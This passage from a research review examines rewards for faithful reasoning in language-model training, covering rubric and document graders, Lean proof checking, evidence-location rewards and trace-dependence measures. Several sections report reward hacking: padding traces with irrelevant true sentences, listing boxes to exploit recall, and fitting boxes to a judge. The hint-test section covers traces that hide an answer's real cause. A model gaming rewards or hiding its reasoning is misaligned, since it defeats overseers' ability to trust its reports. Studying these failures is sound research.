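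The human labels also allow a direct comparison of the two models, which gives much weaker support for the rubric. People found flaws in 152 of the answer-trained model's 403 right answers (38%) and in 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33%). The difference could easily be due to chance. It may also understate the improvement, because the rubric-trained model got more questions right and the additional ones were probably harder, and right answers to harder questions were more often flawed (14% on MATH-500 and 53% on OlympiadBench). Still, the share of right answers that were lucky seems to have fallen far less than the 71% drop in miracle steps would suggest.

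One reason may be that the flaw counts leave out solutions that Gemini gave full marks. Mang and colleagues excluded these because a rubric reward cannot correct a flaw that the rubric misses. That makes sense for studying what the reward can do, but it leaves out some of the guessing that remains. They also did not test whether the gains came from the rubrics, or whether marks from a model as strong as Gemini would have worked just as well without them.

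### Checking each step against a document

When a question comes with documents, a grader can check the trace against them. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) applies evidence faithfulness to each step, counting a step as faithful if every claim in it is supported by the documents or follows logically from them. In its human-labelled test set of 437 traces, 49.5% of those with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. Pham, Le and Luu chose traces on which judge models disagreed, so the percentage is not an estimate for ordinary use.

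They then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO. The task reward measured word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, with a penalty for leaving out the steps or the final answer. A second version added a term from a process reward model, a 4-billion-parameter model that marked each step as faithful or unfaithful. The table gives answer scores for logic questions about a short passage and for questions that require facts from several documents. Two judge models, one Qwen and one Gemma, measured faithfulness.

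| Model | Training reward | Logic questions | Multi-document questions | Faithfulness (Qwen judge) | Faithfulness (Gemma judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Task only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | Task and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Task only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | Task and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
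| 8B | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Task only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Task and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

The results for the smallest model, at 1.7B, fit the argument well. The task reward alone greatly improved its answers to multi-document questions but lowered its faithfulness from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding the step term raised faithfulness to 74.6 and improved the answers a little more. The 8B model showed the same pattern, with smaller changes. But the 4B model's faithfulness did not fall under the task reward, and the step term raised it by only about a point. The step term never reduced answer scores in this experiment, but it had a large effect on faithfulness only in the 1.7B model.

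The judges were not fully independent of the reward. Pham and colleagues trained the step grader on labels from three judge models, one of which was the Qwen judge in the table. Another labeling model came from the same Gemma family as the table's second judge. The faithfulness scores are also averages over all traces, including those with wrong answers, so they cannot show whether a smaller share of the right answers were lucky guesses.

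Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, did look at right answers separately, in models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. When the final answer is correct, their reward gives each sentence of the trace +1 if the source supports it and −1 if it doesn't. When the answer is wrong, the whole trace gets −1. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly answered questions about news articles, the average share of unsupported sentences in its traces was 21.0% before training and 6.1% after. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 8.3% to 5.1%. With answer-only GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final answers became more faithful to the articles, but the key steps of its reasoning became less faithful.

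The step score alone was easy to exploit. The models learned to pad their traces with true sentences that contributed nothing, so Nie and colleagues had to penalize long sentences and traces with many sentences. Without the sentence-length penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer score dropped from 56.8 to 32.7.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether an unfaithful trace does any harm when the answer is right. They collected traces in which a model had misread an article but answered correctly, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the misread part. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of the new questions and the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 49%. These rates are inflated because they kept the hardest of five questions in each case, but they suggest that a model can answer correctly by luck and still have a misunderstanding that causes errors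 on later questions.

### Search agents that ignore what they find

Search agents answer questions by alternating between reasoning, sending queries to a search engine and reading the results. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, measure their faithfulness at three points:

- **Think-search:** does the query follow from the reasoning just before it?
- **Information-think:** does the reasoning after a search make proper use of the results? This is a form of evidence faithfulness.
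- **Think-answer:** does the last piece of reasoning support the final answer? This is a form of answer consistency.

Researchers found that agents trained on final answers usually searched for what their reasoning called for, but often made poor use of the results. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent, scored 0.935 on one set of questions for matching its searches to its reasoning (think-search), but only 0.564 on a harder set for using the results in its reasoning (information-think).

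A version of Search-R1 with an additional format reward got 43.6% of its answers exactly right, compared with 43.1% for the original. But its information-think score was 0.363, compared with 0.608, and its think-answer score was 0.150, compared with 0.808. It often went straight from one search to the next without discussing the results. In one trace, the last piece of reasoning is only that the agent needs to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. The agent then immediately gives the correct answer, Wilhelm Röntgen, and nothing in the reasoning shows whether it came from the documents or from memory.

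Xu and colleagues' training method, VERITAS, adds two of the measures to the answer reward:

R = R_answer + 0.05 R_information-think + 0.02 R_think-answer.

They gave think-search a weight of zero because the agents already did well on it. Weights above 0.05 on the other terms made the answers worse. For information-think they needed a judge cheap enough to run throughout training, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its verdicts matched a human's on 91 of 100 test cases, although the human was one of the researchers. The think-answer term only checks whether the answer's text appears in the preceding reasoning.

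The best version used only the information-think term. It raised average accuracy over seven sets of questions from 43.1% to 44.7% and the information-think score from 0.608 to 0.697. Three repeats of the training all reached between 44.2% and 44.6%, so the small gain in accuracy seems real. The gain in faithfulness is harder to interpret, because the grader that supplied the reward also measured the result. The information-think score rose from 0.762 to 0.933 on one set of single-fact questions, but only from 0.349 to 0.354 on a set that requires combining facts.

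These results depend on adding the faithfulness term late. The agent first trained on answers alone for one pass through the data, and the faithfulness term then grew to full strength over the next half pass. When the term was at full strength from the start, the information-think score reached 0.766 but accuracy was only 43.3%. Xu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the evidence for that is weak because accuracy was no lower than with the answer reward alone. Adding the term early may have helped the agent use evidence better without making its answers more accurate.

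### Using a proof checker

Judge models make mistakes that a formal proof checker does not. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on logic problems using Lean, a language in which software can verify every step of a proof. Each problem gives some premises and a statement that is true, false or unknown. The model writes an argument for each possibility before choosing an answer. It includes a Lean proof of the statement in the argument for "true" and a Lean proof of its negation in the argument for "false", but no proof in the argument for "unknown".

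One problem asks whether a man called Elian has bad taste. The premises imply that he is experienced and therefore can't be both sophisticated and lacking in refinement. He is sophisticated, so he doesn't lack refinement. He must either lack refinement or have good taste, so he has good taste. The premises rule out having both good and bad taste, so the answer is "false". A blind guess would be right a third of the time, but Lean accepts a proof of the negation only if each of these steps is valid.

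The whole response earns a reward for a correct answer in the right format. Each of the three arguments also gets its own score, based on whether its verdict is right and whether that verdict is consistent with the proof and the final answer. The first two can also earn credit for a valid proof. If the model correctly answers "true" but its proof fails, the argument for "true" earns credit for the verdict but none for the proof or for consistency. Each argument's advantage applies only to its own text, so training can reinforce a good argument and discourage a bad one in the same response.

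The argument-level scores improved accuracy only when each was applied to the argument it rated. With an 8-billion-parameter model, answer-and-format GRPO reached 92.70% accuracy, and adding the scores raised this to 93.67%. When Chen and colleagues applied each argument's score to the whole response, accuracy was 90.76%, lower than without the scores. When they swapped the scores of the arguments for "true" and "false", it fell to 72.75%.

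The improvement from correct scoring is less impressive, at roughly 16 of 1,700 test questions. Even GRPO with random rewards reached 91.94%. Translating the problems into Lean had a much larger effect than any reward, raising the untrained model from 80.70% to 90.00%. The full system's 96.53% includes up to three rounds of proof repair at test time, so it does not measure the effect of the reward alone.

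Chen and colleagues report accuracy but not how many correct answers lacked a valid proof, which would have been the obvious measure of lucky guessing. Their method also leaves "Unknown" easy to guess, because that answer requires no proof. Failing to prove either of the other answers does not show that "Unknown" is correct. Lean also doesn't check the ordinary sentences around a proof or whether the formal premises mean the same as the original ones.

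### What each grader needs

Each of these graders has something to compare the trace with, which partly answers DeepSeek-AI's objection that learned graders are unreliable. But each one can work only where that comparison is available.

| Grader | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (Uesato and colleagues) | A reference solution and people who understand the subject | Subtle mistakes, on which annotators often disagree |
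| Rubric grader (Mang and colleagues) | A marking scheme for each problem, from a model able to solve it | Flaws that the scheme does not anticipate |
| Document grader (Pham, Nie, Xu and their colleagues) | Source texts that contain the evidence | True but useless sentences, and errors in the sources themselves |
| Proof checker (Chen and colleagues) | A faithful translation into a formal language | Everything outside the formal proof |

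Cost is the main obstacle to using human graders. Uesato and colleagues ended up with usable labels for only 1,560 solutions, far too few to grade every rollout in a modern training run. A grader with a rubric marks the solution as a whole, so nobody has to define a single step, but a person or model must first solve the problem well enough to write the rubric. This is a difficulty for a laboratory trying to train a model beyond the abilities of existing ones. A document grader is the easiest to extend to new questions because it does not need to know the answer. However, it can establish only that the sources support a claim, and a trace can contain many supported claims that are irrelevant to its answer. The proof checker is the most reliable of the four but the hardest to use outside logic and mathematics.

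All four also score the finished text, so a model that recalls the answer first and then writes a sound derivation for it can get full marks from any of them.

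## The case for making the model locate its evidence

Deciding whether a reasoning trace is sound usually takes a capable judge. It is simpler to make the model point to the line of code, the part of a photograph or the stretch of video that determines the answer. Software can often check the model's choice against a stored location, and a model that is only guessing will rarely pick the right one.

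### The odds of guessing a location

Suppose a fifty-line function contains a security flaw on one line. A model has to say whether the function is flawed and, if so, which line contains the flaw. A model that guesses at random gets the verdict right half the time, but it gets both the verdict and the line right with probability 1/2 × 1/50 = 1/100.

Suppose the model finds the flaw in one attempt in five and guesses in the rest. Its verdict is right in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of attempts, and two thirds of those are lucky guesses. It gets both the verdict and the line right in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8% of attempts, and only about 4% of those are lucky guesses.

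Real guesses are less random than this, because flaws cluster around risky operations such as copying memory. If five lines look dangerous and the model picks one of them, a guess gets both the verdict and the line right one time in ten, and the lucky share rises to 29%. The calculation also counts only fully correct attempts. In a weighted sum, a guess with the right verdict and the wrong line still earns the points for the verdict, so with a location term guessing earns less than investigating but still earns something.

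In photographs, a correct answer is also easier to guess than a correct location. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces TreeBench, a set of 405 multiple-choice questions about small objects in crowded scenes. The relevant objects cover about 3% of the picture on average, so a random point would rarely land on one. But when the researchers masked those objects, six models still answered 29% to 34% of the questions correctly, little better than always choosing option A (28.6%).

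*EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer questions about videos in their own words and give the evidence for their answers. Each piece of evidence consists of a time interval and a description of what happens in it, and it counts only if both match a reference closely enough. GPT-5.6 Luna got 32.1% of the answers right by a strict standard, but its evidence score was only 10.6 out of 100. Human participants scored about 56 on both measures. Because the two scales differ, the gap between the model's scores doesn't measure how many of its answers were lucky, but locating and describing the evidence was clearly much harder for the model than answering.

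### Checking citations against a map of the code

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, trained a model called VulAgentRL to find security flaws and cite the code that proves them. In a sample of 138 flawed functions, Claude Opus 4.8 classified 99 as needing evidence from elsewhere in the project to be judged. One of the flawed functions, from the communications library PJSIP, looks harmless because it only reads the next character of a text and moves on. The flaw becomes visible only in a type definition and in another function, which can move the reading position past the end of the text.

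VulAgentRL uses a code property graph, a map of the whole project that combines the structure of the code, the order in which it runs and the paths along which data flows. Every node in the graph has a permanent number. The model can query the graph to find which functions call a given function, which functions it calls, or where a value came from. It then reports a verdict, the class of weakness and the numbers of the nodes that support its conclusion. A program can compare these numbers with a reference list exactly, so nobody has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same piece of code.

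The reference lists came from a teacher model, Claude Opus 4.7, which investigated the functions with the same tools. For flawed functions, Li and colleagues told the teacher the class of weakness but not where the flaw was. They kept an investigation only if its verdict was right and every cited node existed and lay within two steps of the function. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, to imitate these investigations before training it with GRPO. The imitation stage was essential because a copy that skipped it never made a query during reinforcement learning, so there were no investigations for the reward to reinforce.

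The reward is

R = 0.6 R_verdict + 0.2 R_evidence + 0.2 R_class.

The verdict term is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The class term is 1 for the exact class of weakness and 0.5 for its direct parent or child in a standard catalogue, but it applies only when the function is flawed and the model says so. The evidence term is the F1 score

R_evidence = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of the model's cited nodes that the teacher also cited, and R on the right-hand side is the share of the teacher's nodes that the model found.

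For example, suppose the teacher cited four nodes and the model cites three, two of which match. Then P is 2/3, R is 1/2 and the evidence term is 0.57. With a correct verdict and a parent class, the total is 0.6 + 0.11 + 0.1 = 0.81. If the model instead cited forty nodes, including all four of the teacher's, the evidence term would fall to 0.18.

Li and colleagues chose the weights so that a correct verdict always earns more than a wrong one. They write that a wrong verdict could earn at most 0.4 from the other two terms, but their rule for the class term gives a wrong verdict no class credit, so the limit is 0.2 and the reward is safer than they claim. A correct verdict with no valid evidence earns 0.6, three times as much as a wrong verdict with perfect evidence, so a wrong answer cannot outscore a right one here, as one did in the bridge question.

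To test the model, Li and colleagues used pairs of functions, one from before a security fix and one from after it. A pair counts as correct only if the model calls the old version flawed and the new version safe. They added one part of the training at a time:

| Training so far | Pairs correct | Accuracy on single functions | Queries per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 52.3% | 0 |
| Imitating the teacher | 26.4% | 54.5% | 7.6 |
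| Plus the verdict reward | 27.7% | 56.7% | 5.6 |
| Plus the class reward | 28.9% | 58.6% | 4.6 |
| Plus the evidence reward | 37.8% | 63.3% | 4.3 |

Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right, so the model trained on verdicts alone did barely better than chance. It called both versions flawed in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for the fully trained model. Of the three reward terms, the evidence reward made by far the largest difference.

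This is the clearest support for location rewards in code, but it has several weaknesses. The dataset contains 1,122 functions. If about a tenth of them were in the test set, as the planned split implies, the last step in the table amounts to about ten pairs. Li and colleagues tested the statistical significance of VulAgentRL's lead over rival systems but not of the steps in the table. They also say that training on verdicts alone leads to predictions without evidence, but the model trained this way made more queries per function than the fully trained one, so it was still investigating, though less effectively.

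The teacher's role also complicates the explanation. Unlike the verdict reward, the evidence reward draws on a stronger model's selection of the relevant code, and this extra teaching might account for much of the gain. A model that proves the flaw in a different way from the teacher gets little or no credit for its evidence. Li and colleagues also report no test score for the cited nodes, so their results show that verdicts improved but not how often a correct verdict came with the right evidence.

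### Measuring overlap in pictures and videos

Photographs have no numbered nodes, so developers usually compare the box that a model draws with a box that an annotator drew. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not overlap.

TreeVGR, the 7-billion-parameter model that Wang, Li and colleagues trained alongside TreeBench, earns equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and accurate boxes. With M true boxes b and N drawn boxes d, the box reward is the average of two scores:

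Recall = (1/M) Σₖ maxᵢ IoU(dᵢ, bₖ)

Precision = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ IoU(dᵢ, bₖ)

Recall is computed by matching each true box to the drawn box that fits it best, and precision by matching each drawn box to the true box that fits it best. If two objects matter and the model draws a perfect box around only one of them, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and the reward is 0.75. Adding a second box around empty wall lowers both precision and the reward to 0.5.

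The reward includes a precision score because the model exploited recall. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, the model listed box after box to cover every possibility and never reached an answer. Its average overlap with the true boxes rose to 78.3%, compared with 44.0% with both scores, but its accuracy fell to zero.

The same problem arises with time intervals. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LongVT*, train a model to search long videos for brief events. One of their questions asks which foot a French footballer used for an equalising volley. The model skims the match, picks an interval and calls a tool that returns more frames from it. Its reward adds a time score to the scores for the answer and the format:

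R_time = length of the overlap / length of the two intervals combined.

If the goal lasts from 40:00 to 40:20 and the model picks 40:10 to 40:40, the overlap is 10 seconds and the combined interval is 40 seconds, so the time score is 10/40, or 0.25. Picking the entire 90-minute match would score about 0.004. A recall reward would give that choice full marks, because the match includes the goal.

Yang and colleagues tested the time rewards on a benchmark for locating events in videos. Average overlap was 21.2% without a time reward, 21.6% with the recall reward and 27.2% with the overlap reward. The overlap reward taught the model to choose better intervals, but the comparison doesn't show that its answers improved because it covers only localisation.

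They also used location as a filter. After reinforcement learning, they collected rollouts that had both a correct answer and an overlap of at least 0.3, partly to exclude lucky guesses, and trained the model to imitate them. Its score on their own long-video benchmark rose from 35.9 to 42.0. They did not try a filter that checked only the answer, so it is unclear how much the location requirement contributed.

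### When more than one place holds the evidence

Overlap rewards rely on an annotator having marked the right place. Xia, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *SER*, argue that a video often contains several right places. If a player's shirt number is visible in five shots, any of them supports an answer about the number, but a model that cites the fourth shot may get no reward because the annotator marked only the first.

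They also object that overlap depends heavily on small differences in a box's position. Suppose a model draws a box of the right size but places it five pixels too far right and five too low. The IoU is 0.82 if the box is 100 pixels wide and high, but only 0.14 if it is 10 pixels wide and high. Many of the objects in questions like TreeBench's are small.

Xia and colleagues had three people rate 750 pieces of evidence and compared the ratings with box overlap. The correlation was only 0.17. Their alternative, the Semantic Evidence Reward (SER), asks a judge model whether the evidence supports the answer. The model being trained has to name an object, draw a box around it and give a time. The judge sees the frame with the box on it, an enlarged view of the box's contents, the question and the correct answer. It grades the relevance of the contents, r, and how well the box fits the named object,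 ℓ. The reward for one piece of evidence is

exp(−(τ − t)²/2σ²) × r × ℓ,

where τ is the time the model gave, t is the time of the nearest frame it received and σ is two seconds. Because the scores are multiplied, a tight box around an irrelevant object earns nothing. The time factor is weaker than it looks, since it measures the distance to any frame the model received, not to the moment that matters. Only the relevance score can penalise a model for choosing the wrong moment.

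The judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.71, so on this evidence the judge is a much better measure than overlap. It also requires no annotated boxes, so a model can train on ordinary collections of questions and answers about videos.

The relevance term in *RSAT* is a similar check for tables. It averages the small language model's estimates over all the steps of a trace:

R_support = (1/K) Σₖ P(the cells cited in step k imply step k),

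where K is the number of steps. If a step claims that "Team A had 15 wins", the cited cells have to contain the team's name and the number.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VULPO*, use a judge to grade explanations of security flaws. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, has the public description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. For a flawed function, it checks whether the model identified the code that the patch removed. For a repaired function, it checks whether the model explained how the added code prevents the flaw. It separately grades the model's account of the cause. Both grades can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward is

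R = 0.4 r_verdict + g(0.2 r_location + 0.4 r_cause) + r_format.

The verdict score is +1 or −1. The gate g is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, so a model with the wrong verdict earns no points for locating the right code. The format score is −0.2 for a badly formatted response and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict with no useful explanation earns 0.4, and one with the right location and cause earns 1.

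Grading the cause separately makes sense because a model can point to the right line for the wrong reason. In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, training on the verdict alone was unstable and gave the worst results. Adding a score for the location helped somewhat, and adding a score for the cause helped most. But the cause score had twice the weight of the location score, so the experiment does not compare the two on equal terms.

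The judge in *VULPO* seems reliable. The researchers checked 400 of its decisions by hand and disagreed with one. When a judge from a different model family graded the finished model, the share of correctly judged pairs was 22.3%, compared with 22.6% under the original judge. The judge has the patch and a description of the flaw, which probably makes its task much easier than assessing an explanation without them.

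### Better locations, sometimes better answers

Three of these projects trained otherwise similar models with and without the location reward and measured both locations and answers. For TreeVGR and SER, the location scores below are average box overlap and the answer scores are accuracy. For *RSAT*, the location score is the support score and the answer score is word overlap with the reference answer.

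| Model | Location score without the reward | Location score with it | Answer score without the reward | Answer score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeVGR, photographs | 27.2 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 50.4 |
| SER, videos | 12.4 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 61.6 |
| *RSAT*, tables (Qwen, 7B) | 11.7 | 97.7 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| *RSAT*, tables (Llama, 8B) | 3.1 | 97.2 | 63.8 | 64.7 |

The reward improved the locations in every case, but it clearly improved the answers only in TreeVGR. The *RSAT* results are the hardest to reconcile with the argument. Without the support reward, the models cited real cells almost at random and answered about as well as before, so their answers did not come from the cells they cited. With the reward, the citations improved greatly but the answers hardly changed. The models may have learned to cite better without changing how they worked out their answers.

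*RSAT*'s citations may also be worse than their scores indicate. The same small language model supplied the reward and graded the final results. Some models ended up writing a single step per response. A step that only repeats a cell's contents gets a high support score, even if it leaves out the comparison or calculation the question requires.

SER's result is more independent, because the judge supplied the reward while box overlap measured the outcome. Relying on a measure that SER's developers criticise is a little odd, but the improvement shows that the model learned more than how to score well with the judge. The experiment did not include a copy of the same model trained on box overlap. Xia and colleagues instead compare SER, which scored 49.6 on their overall measure, with Open-o3-Video, an earlier system that was trained differently and scored 46.6.

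Another experiment by Xia and colleagues shows the danger of using a judge. With the answer reward at a weight of 1, they raised the weight of the evidence reward from 0.5 to 1. Average box overlap fell from 18.5% to 0.5%, while accuracy barely changed, from 59.1% to 59.7%. They suspect that the model had learned to draw boxes that satisfied the judge but had little to do with its reasoning. VulAgentRL avoids this problem by comparing node numbers, although the comparison is only as reliable as the teacher's list.

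TreeVGR's 12-point improvement is the best evidence that learning to locate objects can make answers more accurate. But the gain was only about three points on each of two other benchmarks, and it is not certain that better localisation caused it. When Wang and colleagues rewarded precision without recall, accuracy on TreeBench was 45.4%, more than seven points higher than with no box reward, even though average overlap was 20.6% rather than 27.2%. At least part of the improvement must have come from something other than higher overlap, perhaps from drawing fewer irrelevant boxes.

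### Finding the evidence without using it

Even a model that located evidence perfectly would still get many questions wrong. Wang and colleagues gave several models the coordinates of the relevant objects in TreeBench along with the questions. OpenAI's o3 improved from 54.8% to 58.3% and Gemini-2.5-Pro from 54.1% to 61.0%, so both still got about four questions in ten wrong. Some of the questions ask where an object is from the point of view of a person in the photograph, which a model cannot work out from their positions alone. In the same analysis, overlap between the predicted and correct regions was closely related to accuracy on questions about what an object looks like, but less so on questions that required further reasoning.

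A model can also describe the relevant part of a picture correctly but later drop or contradict that description, which *Faithful-MR1* (2026) calls the perception–reasoning disconnect. Across the training methods the paper compares, accuracy rose with how faithfully the models used what they had perceived, not with how much of the relevant visual evidence they covered.

TreeVGR has this problem despite its box reward. When Kancheti and colleagues, who developed Faithful GRPO, tested TreeVGR for answer consistency, its final answer contradicted its trace in 26.0% of cases. Nothing in its reward discourages this. In the earlier question about which object is nearest the door, TreeVGR could draw perfect bounding boxes around the box and the lamp, argue for the lamp, then answer "box" and still receive full marks for the answer, the format and the locations.

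Accurate bounding boxes very likely mean that the model found the relevant objects, because it would rarely draw such boxes by chance. But they do not show that it used those objects to reach its answer. It might have guessed the answer "box" from the wording of the question and then looked for a box to draw around. In SER, the judge has the correct answer when it assesses whether the evidence is relevant, so evidence that the model found after choosing its answer can score as highly as evidence that led to it.

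## The case for rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on

A trace can be accurate, well cited and consistent with its answer even if the answer was fixed before the model began writing the trace. Rubrics, document graders, proof checkers and box overlap all score finished text, so they cannot detect this. Some researchers therefore want the reward to include a test in which a program changes the trace and checks whether the answer changes too.

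In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of how the model works, and that anyone who relies on that reasoning should first test whether it is faithful.

Another argument for rewarding dependence builds on the theorem by Wen and colleagues, in which training with answer-only rewards favours valid traces because they reach the right answer more often than invalid ones. If the model's answer to a question does not depend on what it writes, both kinds of trace succeed equally often, and the reward no longer favours valid reasoning. A reward for dependence is meant to make training favour it again.

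### Cutting the trace and hiding the question

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, propose two measures that can also serve as rewards. The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the trace after each token and makes the model answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its original answer after the first k of the trace's T tokens, and p_T the probability after all of them. Then

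CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two probabilities are. For probabilities p and q with midpoint m,

JS(p, q) = H(m) − ½[H(p) + H(q)],

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability x. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are equal and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose the trace for the four-option train question has only four places to cut. The first half repeats the question, so the probability of "60" stays at 0.25. The third quarter divides 150 by 2.5, and the probability rises to 0.95 and stays there. The divergence between 0.25 and 0.95 is 0.42, so CIR is (0.42 + 0.42 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.21. If the model had recognised the question and the probability of "60" had been 0.95 from the start, the same words would have a CIR of 0.

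The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. A program deletes the final answer from the trace t, leaving t′. A verifier model, GPT-4o-mini, then answers twice, once from the question q and t′ and once from t′ alone:

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise,

where ŷ is the verifier's answer. The division trace still contains the distance and the time, so the verifier should get 60 both ways and SR is 1. The trace about regional trains loses its only number. A verifier that sees the question may still work out 60, but one that sees only the trace cannot, so SR is 0.

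CIR would not distinguish these two traces. If 60 appears in the remark about regional trains at the same point where the other trace does the division, the probabilities can follow the same path and both traces score 0.21. SR compares the verifier's two answers with each other and does not check every step. Because a trace with gaps can score 1, a low score is more informative than a high one.

### Forty tasks with an answer-only reward

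Qinan Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 40 automatically checked tasks from the Reasoning Gym collection, with 20,000 training examples per task. The tasks include geometry, number puzzles, ciphers and rotating a grid of numbers. The reward depended only on the answer.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks the final CIR was below 0.1, so cutting the trace short made almost no difference to the answer. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

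The prompt instructed the models to put their "reasoning process here" between two tags. In one extreme trace, from the end of training on a number puzzle called futoshiki, a Llama model of similar size wrote exactly those words as its reasoning.

To test whether the low-scoring traces helped, Qinan Yu and colleagues trained more copies of the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 points more accurate on average than the copies that wrote traces. On tasks where at least one measure stayed higher, the copies that wrote traces were 18 points more accurate. So the measures seem to identify tasks where the model uses its reasoning.

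The same training gave better results on harder mathematics. On the most difficult level of the MATH benchmark, it raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Many of the 40 tasks may be ones a small model can learn to do without writing out its reasoning.

Results vary widely among larger models. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning traces of 16 models. On school mathematics, a deletion changed the answer 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, 91% to 93% for two DeepSeek-R1 models, and 9% for GPT-5.4. They attribute the higher rates to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But these are finished products that differ in many other ways, and they classed Grok-4 as lacking such training partly because of how it behaved in the test.

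A test that deletes one sentence at a time can also miss an answer's dependence on the reasoning. Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of the mathematics questions right when told to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out its reasoning, yet removing any one sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Its answers evidently depended on the reasoning as a whole rather than on any particular sentence.

### A few good examples, or an extra reward

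Qinan Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, used OpenAI's o3-mini to write clear worked solutions, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. Then they ran the usual reinforcement learning, with rewards based only on the answer.

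Without the examples, CIR ended at about 0.05, SR below 0.1 and accuracy at about 30%. Two to eight examples raised CIR to between 0.18 and 0.28 and SR to between 0.45 and 0.5. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. With 512, CIR was no higher, but SR reached about 0.75. Accuracy with the larger sets of examples ended between roughly 50% and 63%.

This is a large effect for so little data, but it does not show that the answer's dependence on the reasoning caused the higher accuracy. The solutions from o3-mini also taught the model how to do the tasks, and a model that learns a workable step-by-step method will naturally rely on its steps.

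The second remedy was a joint reward that needed no examples from a stronger model:

R = R_answer + α SR, or R = R_answer + β CIR.

To save computation, the CIR term was computed by cutting the trace at only ten points. With weights of 1, each term raised its own measure and generally raised the other too. Final accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer-only reward. In three further runs with the CIR term, accuracy again ended level with the answer-only reward, although it rose more slowly at first. On tasks where the untrained model almost never succeeded, neither term reliably improved accuracy.

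The obvious way to cheat on SR is to copy the question into the trace, so that the verifier has the question whether or not it is supplied separately. Scores also improved on a stricter version of the measure that first deletes any paraphrase of the question from the trace, so simple copying is unlikely to explain the gains.

### The hint test

A different test of dependence adds a known influence to the prompt. Researchers ask a question once as it stands and once with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the trace mentions the hint's influence. A trace that presents the new answer as reached through independent reasoning leaves out the real cause.

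Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied this test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Jia and Mu's (2026) summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, models trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes how this rate changed in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model during answer-only training on ordinary mathematics problems without hints. When tests added wrong hints, the model admitted following them less and less often as training went on. The paper also describes an experiment that changed the training step instead of the reward, so that only the tokens of the trace contributed directly to the update. Accuracy without hints was the same, and the trace reflected the hint at least implicitly in about 90% of the cases where the model followed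 it. But the model still followed wrong hints about as often as under ordinary training.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that failing to mention a hint does not prove a reasoning trace unfaithful, because a short trace cannot list every influence on an answer and may be incomplete without being false. In three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the traces behind hint-driven answers failed a test that requires the trace to mention the hint. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced those traces with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so some traces affected the answer without mentioning the hint.

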